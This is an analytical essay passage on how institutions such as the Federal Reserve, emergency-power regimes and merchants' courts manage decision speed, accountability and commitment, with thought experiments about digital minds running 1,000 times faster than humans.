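President Trump signed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, on 27 March, 24 days after the Fed's first rate cut and 12 days after the Sunday meeting. This was very quick for Congress, which had already passed two smaller relief laws that month. The Fed can lend money and buy assets, but unlike Congress it cannot send a cheque to a waiter who has lost his job. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said that only fiscal policy could reach the affected workers and industries directly, FocusEconomics reported.

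The CARES Act also set aside up to $454 billion to support the Fed's lending, so Congress in effect approved what the Fed had begun and funded more of it. Companies found it easier to borrow soon after the Fed announced its corporate bond programmes on 23 March, although the Fed bought nothing under them until May. Investors seem to have believed the Fed's promise, but the CARES Act followed so closely that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the announcement and the Act.

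### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, or more than $1 million a second if spread over ten hours. The Fed's review of the failure, led by its vice chair, Michael Barr, found that the bank expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals came to about 85% of its deposits.

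California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, but about 94% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. The FDIC first announced that insured depositors would have their money by Monday, while everyone else would get part of theirs within a week and wait for the rest. On Sunday evening the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury announced that all depositors would have all their money on Monday. The Fed also offered other banks loans against government bonds at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond it could sell for only $85.

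The agencies could do this in a weekend because Congress had written the necessary exception into law three decades earlier. Since 1991 the FDIC has normally had to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. It may make an exception to protect financial stability if two thirds of its own board, two thirds of the Fed's board and the Treasury secretary agree. The secretary must consult the president first.

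| | March 2020 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors or depositors | Share prices fell 18% in six weeks | Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day |
| Fed and other agencies | Seven hours from the start of the Sunday meeting to the planned announcement | Four days from the bank's announcement to full protection |
| Congress | CARES Act 12 days after the Sunday meeting | No change to the insurance limit by the end of the year |

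The weekend still helped the agencies. The main system for large payments between banks was closed, so worried depositors elsewhere could do little between Friday evening and Monday morning. A mind at k = 1,000 would experience those roughly 65 hours as more than seven years. If fast depositors could move money at any hour, the agencies would have had to decide on Thursday.

The Fed was also much slower in supervision than in emergency response. Barr's review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks had, and that supervisors had taken too long to make it fix its problems.

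### Why legislatures delegate

Speed is one reason to delegate, and expertise is another. At the Sunday meeting in 2020, one official asked why prices weren't matching buyers and sellers of government bonds. Lorie Logan, who ran the Fed's market operations, explained that the buyers wanted the newest bonds while the sellers had older ones. Dealers couldn't sell the older bonds they held and had no room for more, so lending to them hadn't worked. The Fed would have to buy the bonds from them. A legislature would have had trouble learning this in time, let alone writing it into a bill.

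But speed and expertise don't explain why the delegate should be independent, since a president can also act within hours and hire economists. The main argument for independence is about promises. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it for monetary policy in 1983.

Suppose that unemployment is 6% whenever people correctly foresee inflation. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by one point, because employers are paying wages they agreed before prices rose. The government would like 4% unemployment and no inflation, and it measures its loss as

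L = π² + (u − 4)²,

where π is inflation and u is unemployment, both in per cent.

1. The government promises zero inflation. If workers believe it and it keeps its word, unemployment is 6% and the loss is 0 + 4 = 4.
2. Once workers have signed contracts on that basis, the government can do better by creating 1% inflation. Unemployment falls to 5% and the loss is 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Workers can see this coming, so they don't believe the promise and ask for higher wages. The process stops at 2% inflation, where any further surprise would cost the government as much as it gained. Since everyone expected 2%, unemployment is still 6%, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8.

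The government would have been better off if it had been unable to break its promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency because the plan that is best in advance stops being best once other people have relied on it.

Barro and Gordon also considered whether a government's reputation could solve the problem. A government that breaks its promise gains 2 this year, but if workers then expect 2% inflation next year, it loses 4 that year. It therefore keeps its word if it values next year at more than half as much as this one, a condition that is hard to meet just before an election. Speed makes this worse, just as it weakens the deterrent effect of a late court penalty. If wage contracts last a calendar year, a government at k = 1,000 that discounted the future by 0.1% per subjective year would value next year at 37% of this one and break its promise.

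### Rogoff's conservative central banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Workers would then expect less inflation, because they would know the banker was less tempted to create it.

The drawback appears when a shock hits after workers have signed their contracts, raising or lowering unemployment by two points with equal probability. The decision-maker minimises π² + λ(u − 4)², where λ is the weight they put on unemployment. Average inflation is then 2λ, and a shock of size e leaves unemployment at 6 + e/(1 + λ). The last column of the table uses society's weight, λ = 1.

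| Who decides | Average inflation | Unemployment after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government, λ = 1 | 2% | 7% | 10 |
| Conservative banker, λ = ¼ | 0.5% | 7.6% | about 7 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation, λ = 0 | 0% | 8% | 8 |

Society does best here with a moderately conservative central banker, because one who ignored unemployment altogether would keep prices steady but do nothing in a recession.

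In this argument, the banker and the government see the same shock and respond at the same moment, so the banker does not need to be fast. The banker is useful only because the two have different preferences and the government cannot easily replace the banker.

The same concern appears in American history. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts that the Continental Congress printed so much money for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands", and in 1781 it gave a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders the power to create money. Alexander Hamilton later argued that even a suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit. The need to act fast in a panic was mainly an argument for having a central bank at all, especially after the Panic of 1907 brought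 down 130 banks and led Congress to create the Fed.

Economists have disputed how well the theory fits real central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no obvious loss of growth. This link may exist because voters who hate inflation push for both low inflation and an independent bank. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, wrote that he had never seen colleagues tempted to create surprise inflation as the theory describes.

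Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that a legislature can undo the delegation as easily as it could break the original promise. If it can dismiss the banker whenever it wants surprise inflation, workers have no reason to expect less inflation. The best reply is that Congress needs months and a public debate to change the Federal Reserve Act, so workers and investors can see the change coming and revise their contracts. A Congress of fast minds could repeal the Act within hours, which would make its promises less credible unless it deliberately made repeal slow.

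### Holding the delegate to its mandate

Congress has given the Fed written goals but has not defined "maximum employment" with a number, so the goals limit the Fed only as far as someone checks how it interprets them. The Fed's chair testifies before committees of both chambers twice a year. The Fed ordinarily publishes minutes three weeks after a policy decision, according to its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, March 15, 2020* (2020). To set up an emergency lending programme, the Fed needs the Treasury secretary's approval and must report to Congress within seven days.

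All of this works at the pace of the people doing the checking. For a delegate at k = 1,000, the intervals would be:

| Control | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on emergency lending | 7 days | 19 years |
| Publication of minutes | 3 weeks | 57 years |
| Testimony to Congress | 6 months | 500 years |
| A governor's full term | 14 years | 14,000 years |

The Fed's committee makes about four scheduled decisions between one round of testimony and the next, few enough for members of Congress to ask about each of them. A delegate at k = 1,000 that met as often in subjective time would make about 4,000. To question the delegate after every four decisions, as Congress does with the Fed's chair, the committees would have to hold a round of hearings every four hours and 23 minutes. They could instead examine a sample of the decisions, or hire fast auditors, whom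 someone would then have to check.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can examine the Fed's accounts and emergency lending but not its deliberations on monetary policy. An audit also comes after the money has gone out, so it is useful mainly because officials know beforehand that it will happen. Congress can't pressure the Fed through annual spending bills, since the Fed sets its own budget.

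The president nominates the seven governors, and the Senate confirms them. One governor's term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can normally expect to fill only two of the seats. This slow turnover is deliberate, because a president who could replace the whole board at once would have Rogoff's banker back under political control.

Courts can review whether the Fed has acted within the law, but they usually take months or years. Judges can keep an official in office while they consider a case, as they did for Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom President Trump tried to dismiss in August 2025. A district court blocked the dismissal after 15 days and the Supreme Court ruled after 308, according to dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). For a governor at k = 1,000, those waits would have lasted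 41 years and more than 800 years.

### Unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out the democratic objection in *Unelected Power* (2018). Voters cannot remove central bankers whose decisions put people out of work, as they can remove legislators who make bad laws. Tucker still thinks a legislature may insulate a body such as a central bank from politics when society has settled on a clear goal and elected politicians would have trouble sticking to it. A people that commits itself in this way is still governing itself. He does not think the need for expertise is enough to justify independence, because experts can advise a minister, and he would leave large choices about who gains and who loses to elected politicians.

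Setting interest rates to control inflation passes this test fairly well, although every change in rates helps either borrowers or savers. The rescues are harder to defend. In 2020 the Fed chose which kinds of company could borrow from its programmes. In 2023 three agencies decided that technology firms with millions in uninsured deposits would lose nothing, and the FDIC recovered the cost through a special charge on other banks. Speed mattered most in these decisions, but they also most obviously favoured some parties over others. Tucker argues that politicians should decide in advance how far a central bank may go in a crisis. The 1991 exception partly did this by naming who had to agree, but it left them to judge which banks were worth the money.

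The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so critics also argue, under the nondelegation doctrine, that Congress may not hand any of it to an agency. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it rejected a challenge to the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. Defenders of delegation say that Congress still makes the important choice when it sets the goal, and that it can take the power back.

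Congress may find it very difficult to take back power it has delegated. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises a separate opinion in which Justice Neil Gorsuch points out that a president would probably veto any bill that reduced the power of agencies under presidential control. Congress can delegate power by a simple majority with the president's signature, but it might need two thirds of both chambers to reverse the decision.

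### What the courts have changed since 2024

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a 40-year-old rule that required judges to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This makes it riskier for an agency to apply an old law to a new technology, because a court may reject its reading years later and leave the problem to Congress. Congress can still give an agency discretion in clear terms, so the decision hardly affects the Fed's choice of interest rate, but it matters for the rules the Fed writes for banks. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* notes that the Court has also limited agencies' use of in-house judges.

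On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about who may dismiss the heads of agencies. The first concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. President Trump had dismissed her in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed dismissal only for neglect of duty or a similar failing. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer to voters for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials, and the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of other commissions at will.

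In the second case, a government official had accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her case continues, because the president had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to respond. It upheld the rule that a president may dismiss a governor only "for cause", citing the independence of the early national banks. It also warned that if any alleged misstep could justify dismissal, governors would have that in mind when they voted. In terms of Rogoff's model, a banker with λ = ¼ who feared dismissal might vote like a politician with λ = 1, and workers would expect higher inflation again.

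The two decisions fit together awkwardly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between them. The three dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The credibility argument is a partial answer, since low inflation is the standard example of a promise that governments are tempted to break. But a government may also be tempted to go easy on a friendly company after promising impartial enforcement, and the Court no longer lets Congress guard against that by protecting trade commissioners from dismissal.

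Cook's position is still uncertain because the Court did not decide whether the allegations would be sufficient cause to fire her. In October, weeks after the Fed raised interest rates against his wishes, Trump set up a committee of three officials to investigate the allegations (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). The committee postponed its hearing to 14 December (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer calls the committee a façade for a decision Trump has already made (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

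Congress could still restrain the other agencies without relying on their members' job security. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority large enough to need votes from the minority party. It warns that such rules could slow agencies down or leave them unable to act. The response to Silicon Valley Bank's failure is some evidence that supermajority rules don't always cause delay, since two boards reached the required two-thirds majorities over a weekend, before the markets opened. But everyone involved could see the emergency, and a commission deciding whether to sue a company would rarely be under that kind of pressure to agree.

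## Emergency powers and their time limits

A standing delegation such as the Federal Reserve's suits problems that a legislature can foresee. For crises it can't foresee, many constitutions let someone, usually the head of the executive, act at once and answer for it later. These powers can include detaining people without charge or seizing property, so lawmakers have long tried to limit how long an emergency may last.

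| Power | Time limit | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Six months, no renewal | The power ends |
| Weimar Germany, Article 48 | None | The power continues |
| France, Article 16 | None | The power continues |
| US War Powers Resolution (1973) | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw | The fighting must stop |
| US National Emergencies Act (1976) | One year, renewable by the president | The power continues if the president renews it |

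In Rome, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) notes that the appointing consul could not choose himself, and that the dictator depended on the Senate for money. About 90 dictators held office over three centuries, and none stayed beyond six months. Sulla and Caesar later revived the title without the limit. Ackerman doubts that a modern state could copy this system, because the time limit would force it to replace a leader like Churchill in the middle of a war.

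Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree when public order was in danger. The Reichstag could revoke a decree by simple majority, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930 the Reichstag revoked a decree that imposed the government's budget. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and soon reissued the decree. The Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933, which suspended basic rights "until further notice", stayed in force until 1945.

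French presidents have used Article 16 once, when generals in Algiers rebelled in April 1961. The revolt collapsed within days, but Charles de Gaulle kept his special powers for more than five months. Since 2008, the constitution has required the Constitutional Council to review any such emergency after 60 days, though the Council can only give an opinion.

The War Powers Resolution requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that deadline, arguing that the limit did not apply because the operation fell outside the definition of "hostilities".

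### Do emergencies end on time?

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in response to emergencies that never ended. Ackerman recounts that by the 1970s Congress had passed 470 statutes giving presidents extra powers in an emergency. President Truman's 1950 declaration, made for the Korean War, was still in force and had become the legal basis for an unrelated embargo on Cuba. The Act cancelled the old emergencies and made new ones lapse after a year unless the president renewed them. It also required each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending them, but by 2004 neither had ever done so.

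The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not overrule a president this way, so Congress now needs the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. It has succeeded only once, in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it himself.

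The Brennan Center for Justice counted close to fifty emergencies in force in 2025. The oldest, which President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, has outlasted its original one-year limit by more than four decades. The number of emergencies still in force shows that a time limit has little effect when the person it restrains can extend it alone. That number alone does not prove abuse, since most of these emergencies support sanctions that Congress may be happy to leave in place.

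Legislators can also suspend their own deadlines for voting on an emergency. The US National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report on a resolution to end an emergency, after which the chamber must vote. In March 2025 the House of Representatives adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end Trump's first tariff emergency. This let members avoid voting on the tariffs for months.

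### 384 days of tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and became the first president to use the law to impose tariffs, which are taxes on imports.

| Date | Event | Days since first order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | Trump orders tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China | 0 |
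| 2 April | He announces tariffs on almost all trading partners | 60 |
| 28 May | The Court of International Trade rules against the tariffs | 116 |
| 29 August | A federal appeals court agrees | 209 |
| 5 November | The Supreme Court hears the case | 277 |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariffs, 6–3 | 384 |

President Trump could change a tariff rate overnight. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% less than a week after imposing it, and to 125% the next day. Together with earlier tariffs, this brought the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%.

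The first judges also ruled fairly quickly. Two toy makers sued on 22 April 2025, and a district court in Washington ruled for them 37 days later (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*). But the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals, so about 70% of the 384 days came after the first court had found them unlawful. In June the Supreme Court refused to speed up its review of the toy makers' petition (*Order List*, 2025), but in September it accepted the case on a faster schedule.

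Customs had collected about $133.5 billion in tariffs by mid-December (Attack of the Fanboy, *Trump administration just handed out $100,000,000,000 in 'Liberation Day' tariff refunds*). The final bill for refunds was $166 billion, owed to more than 330,000 importers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*), or more than $430 million for each day between the first order and the ruling.

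The government had repaid importers more than $115 billion by August 2026, but thousands were still waiting, some because of technical errors or missing paperwork and others because they could not afford a lawyer. A trade court judge held in March that everyone who had paid was entitled to a refund, but the administration wants to pay only those who sued. In November, lawyers for a class of all importers asked the court to order automatic repayment, and the government has until 9 December to respond.

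Only importers can claim refunds, so shoppers who paid higher prices depend on shops to pass the money on. Amazon received about $600 million and said it would return some of that to customers. A refund also comes too late for a business that closed because of the tariffs. But money is among the easiest things for a court to give back, and if the president had used his powers to detain people, no court could have returned the 384 days to them.

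After the ruling, the administration imposed a temporary 10% tariff on imports from everywhere. Congress allows a president to do this for 150 days, at rates of up to 15%. The tariff expired on schedule in July, but the administration replaced it with tariffs on 60 trading partners that it accuses of failing to deal with forced labour. Trump also removed the tariffs he had imposed on Cuba's oil suppliers but kept the emergency in place (Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*).

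### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman proposed a scheme to let a government reassure a frightened public without allowing temporary restrictions on liberty to become permanent. A president could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks if it was not. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. Further extensions would last two months each and require 60% of the vote, then 70%, then 80% each time after that. After about six months, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. He later wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

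The main change is that the emergency ends if legislators do nothing. Ackerman also expects the rising threshold to restrain the president from the first day, since a president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers mildly. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents, because the president might otherwise win later votes by hiding his mistakes. A president who let an emergency lapse could not declare a new one and start again at 50%, because the required majority would fall only as gradually as it had risen.

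The tariffs roughly illustrate what this would change, although Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks. If Congress had approved the first emergency a week after Trump declared it, he would have needed 60% support by 8 April 2025 to extend it. On 2 April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency as it applied to Canada. Unless his supporters had found 12 more votes within days, the Canadian tariffs would have ended ten months before the Supreme Court ruled. Senators might have voted differently if their votes had been decisive.

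In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) strongly oppose the idea behind Ackerman's scheme, which is to set the Constitution partly aside in times of peril. In *The Priority of Morality*, Cole (2004) objects to its provision for detaining suspects without the usual evidence. Ackerman would allow such detention for 45 to 60 days, with decent treatment and compensation for the innocent. But locking up an innocent person is wrong no matter how large a majority approves it.

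The opposite danger is that, if an attack continued for a year, a fifth of the legislators could end the government's powers while it still needed them, or demand favours for their votes. Ackerman assumes that repeated, devastating attacks would keep 80% of legislators united. This may be true of bombs, which everyone can see, but an epidemic or a slow attack on computer systems might never produce that much agreement.

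### Does the law restrain an executive?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would expect little from any such scheme. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislators and judges reach a crisis late, know less about it than the executive does, and usually end up approving what it has done. They think laws like the National Emergencies Act hardly restrain presidents. They think politics does restrain them, because a president needs public support and has to persuade people that he is using his powers in good faith.

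The tariff case is a partial counterexample. The president lost in court on his main economic policy and gave up those tariffs, and his government has repaid most of the money. Posner and Vermeule could reply that he obeyed because defying the Court would have lost him support. That may be so, but if all obedience to law counts as politics, it is hard to see what evidence could refute their argument. It fits the aftermath better, since the president found other statutes to use within months.

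The justices disagreed about how easily Congress could restrain the president. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading of the law, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could do so. He also quoted an earlier justice, Robert Jackson, who warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that Congress was not a "helpless bystander", because either chamber could refuse to fund the collection of the tariffs, and the Senate could hold up the president's nominees.

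Rogelberg writes that the tariffs became a flashpoint in an affordability crisis that hurt Republicans in the November 2026 midterm elections. Those elections came 21 months after the first tariff order, and after the Supreme Court's ruling. A ruler at k = 1,000 would have governed for 1,750 subjective years before facing the voters. Annual spending bills would come up once every thousand subjective years. Posner and Vermeule's political checks therefore depend on calendar time as much as the legal ones do, unless the ruler also needs the support of people who think equally fast.

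### Time limits for fast officials

A Roman dictator's six-month term limited what he could do because he could fight only so many battles and give only so many orders in that time. A dictator who thought 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) would experience the same term as 500 years. Under Ackerman's rules, Congress would first vote after one calendar week. If an official running at that speed issued one emergency order per subjective week, Congress would by then have a thousand orders to review.

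One response is to count the limit in the official's subjective time. At k = 1,000, six subjective months would last four hours and 23 minutes, and Ackerman's week of acting alone would last ten minutes. Human legislators could not assemble that fast. A flood or an epidemic would continue for weeks after the powers lapsed. An official who could copy itself might do centuries of work in those four hours, so the limit would have to cover the combined subjective time of all the copies.

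For detention, the time the prisoner experiences matters more than the time officials experience. Ackerman's 45-day limit would feel like 123 years to a digital mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human (k = 1,000). If the law allowed only 45 subjective days, the police would have to release the prisoner after 65 minutes, perhaps before a human detective had read the file. They could instead slow the prisoner to human speed, so that the detention felt like 45 days. But the prisoner's friends, still at full speed, would have lived more than a century by the end.

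A limit on computation would deal with copies automatically. If n officials run at speed k for t hours, their combined thinking amounts to

n × k × t

subjective hours, and the number of operations their hardware performs should rise roughly in proportion. A hundred officials at k = 1,000 would use the same budget in one hour as one official would use in 100,000 hours at human speed. A meter on the hardware could enforce this without anyone having to decide what counts as an order. More efficient software would get more thought out of the same budget, though, so the legislature would have to keep lowering it. Worse, the limit restricts thinking rather than acting. An official who was running out of computation would have a reason to spend less of it considering whether each order was wise.

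Counting decisions avoids that problem. An emergency law might allow 50 orders before the legislature has to vote again, and officials could think about each one for as long as they liked. But officials could put more into each order. A single tariff order in April 2025 covered almost every country that trades with the United States, with higher rates for dozens of them. An official might also use one order to authorise a subordinate to issue the rest.

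It may be better to limit the effects of emergency powers directly, as Congress did when it capped the temporary tariff at 15%. If Congress had let the president collect no more than $10 billion before a vote, the 2025 tariffs would have reached the limit in about 23 days at their average rate. An official who collected money a thousand times faster would reach it in 33 minutes, but would still have collected only $10 billion. Similar caps could apply to the number of people detained or accounts frozen. A calendar limit would still be necessary, because someone could otherwise be detained indefinitely.

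The legislature would have to choose these caps before it knew how serious the crisis was. If it set them too low, a fast official might use up the permitted orders in the first hour of an attack and then wait a week for human legislators to meet. Attackers at k = 1,000 would have 19 subjective years to exploit that week. The legislature could reduce this risk by capping only acts that are hard to undo. An official could then keep disconnecting suspicious machines for as long as the attack lasted, but would need a vote to erase what was on them.

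## Merchants' courts and blockchain votes that bypass the state

Delegation and emergency powers speed up decisions, but officials still make them. People who find official courts too slow can agree on their own rules, choose their own judges and punish cheats themselves. Legal scholars call this private ordering, and digital minds that faced subjective centuries between hearings would have a strong reason to try it. The usual historical example is medieval merchants' courts. The newest experiments run on blockchains, where a vote can pass and take effect within seconds.

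### Courts for dusty feet

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants travelled to large fairs that lasted a few weeks and often dealt with people they might never see again. England's royal judges sat at Westminster for four terms a year, so a wool buyer who complained of short weight could find the seller gone long before any hearing. English fairs therefore held courts of piepowders, named from the French for "dusty feet". These courts heard claims about debts, thefts and fights at the fair, and could rule within days or hours. William Blackstone, in his *Commentaries* of 1768, called the piepowder court the lowest in England and the most expeditious.

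Advocates of private ordering have made merchants' courts famous. Leeson and Smith (2011), in *The Law Merchant and International Trade*, write that international merchants formed their own courts and applied their own law, known as the law merchant or lex mercatoria, because the authorities did not enforce private commercial contracts. On this account, merchants governed long-distance trade for centuries without police to back them.

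### A judge who keeps records

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, used game theory to show how a judge who cannot seize anything might still keep merchants honest. Suppose two merchants exchange promises to deliver goods later. With numbers chosen for illustration, each merchant's profit in shillings is:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
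|---|---|---|
| Merchant is honest | 10 | −15 |
| Merchant cheats | 20 | 0 |

In a single deal, each merchant earns more by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and neither earns anything. Two merchants who deal every month can do better, since each would lose a valuable partner by cheating. Even merchants who rarely meet can stay honest if everyone hears who has cheated and the next partner punishes the cheat. But at a large fair, people don't hear who has cheated. In the extreme case that Milgrom and colleagues consider, no two merchants meet twice and nobody knows anything about a new partner, so everyone cheats every time.

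They then add a judge, who works as follows (the amounts are again illustrative).

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge 1 shilling to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If either merchant has one, or has failed to ask, they don't trade.
3. A merchant who is honest and gets cheated can sue at a cost of 5, but only after having asked in step 1.
4. The judge orders the cheat to pay the victim 12. Payment is voluntary.
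5. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records it permanently.

A merchant who cheats and then pays ends up with 20 − 1 − 12 = 7, while an honest one gets 10 − 1 = 9. The victim has a reason to sue, because spending 5 brings in 12. The harder problem is getting the cheat to pay. Refusing saves 12 now but gives up a profit of 9 on every later deal. If a shilling at the next deal is worth δ shillings today, those later profits are worth

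9δ / (1 − δ).

This exceeds 12 when δ is above about 0.57, so a merchant who expects to trade again fairly soon will pay.

The same formula limits how large a judgment the judge can enforce. At δ = 0.9 the later profits are worth 81, so no merchant would pay a larger judgment. If a merchant could gain 100 more by cheating than by being honest, no enforceable judgment would deter the cheating. Milgrom and colleagues note that judges at the fairs of Champagne, in France, similarly had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs.

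The wait between deals also matters. Suppose the merchants are digital minds at k = 1,000 that discount the future by 0.1% per subjective year. If they trade only at an annual fair, δ is about 0.37 and their later profits are worth about 5, so a cheat will refuse to pay 12. If they trade once per subjective year, or about every nine hours, δ is 0.999 and their later profits are worth almost 9,000. A private court could therefore work very well for fast minds that trade with one another, but not if their trade has to move at a human pace.

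A corrupt judge might, for example, threaten to report a false unpaid judgment unless a merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants may refuse, because they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand again. The judge then loses a customer and gains nothing. Milgrom and colleagues think it is harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real unpaid judgment, and they do not solve that problem.

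When the system works, no merchant cheats and so none has to sue, but every merchant still pays the judge before every deal. A state that can seize property or jail people makes this fee unnecessary. On this view, merchants could enforce contracts before states took over, and states then did it more cheaply.

### The lords behind the fairs

Historians doubt that merchants were ever this independent. Kadens reports in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that lords owned the fairs, and their officers decided where each seller could stand, inspected goods and set trading hours. The lords also created and staffed the English fair courts, which heard almost any dispute except those about land and the most serious crimes. Merchants sometimes sat as jurors, but most people at a fair were locals buying things like food, livestock and rough cloth.

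*Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2012), a study of the court records of the fair at St Ives, notes that merchants often sued in such local courts, which kept formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. Ipswich and Bristol held piepowder sessions during their fairs but otherwise handled merchant law in the ordinary town court, according to *Market Courts and Lex Mercatoria in Late Medieval England*. Edwards and Ogilvie find in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts in Champagne too.

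The law was not uniform either. Lübeck's law had two rules for how much a cargo's owner owed for transport if the ship was wrecked but the cargo saved, and the statutes of the Hanseatic League, the trading alliance Lübeck belonged to, had a third. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. Kadens (2024), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, argues that the most widespread parts of commercial law came from contracts and statutes. Merchants could cope with local customs because they had brokers and other intermediaries who knew them.

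Merchants also needed speed less than the story suggests. Foreign merchants often stayed for weeks or months, and fair courts sometimes held a case over until the following year. Nor did a boycott always ruin its target. In the fourteenth century the Hanseatic League expelled a merchant named Tideman Bloumeroot and forbade its members to go into partnership with him. He became a moneychanger in Bruges and was one of the richest men in town when he died ten years later.

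Merchants did run some courts. Flemish guilds, for example, told members to take disputes with one another to a judge the guild had elected, not to the English courts. But each guild wanted its own town's rules, which is hard to reconcile with a single law for all merchants.

None of this refutes the model's reasoning. Milgrom and colleagues allow that the judge might be a local official. They also say the Champagne fairs turned away merchants in bad standing and jailed any they caught cheating, so someone had the power to exclude and imprison merchants. Kadens (2004), in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom*, argues that merchants' customs might have failed to regulate trade without public police power behind them. The medieval evidence therefore supports fast, specialised courts better than it supports courts without a state. *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* criticises modern writers who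 use the merchants' example to argue that global corporations should replace conflicting national laws with their own.

### Diamond dealers in New York

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the private legal system of the New York Diamond Dealers Club while it was operating. The club then had about 2,000 members, who could make a binding deal with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". Every member had to agree to take diamond disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators.

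Members brought about 150 disputes a year and settled an estimated 85% of them in compulsory conciliation. In the rest, the arbitrators had to rule within ten days of the hearing, while a New York court could take up to three years. Speed matters because many dealers have little spare cash and cannot easily borrow. A dealer who waits three years for payment may have to stop trading, and a court will usually award interest but not the profits the dealer could have made with the money.

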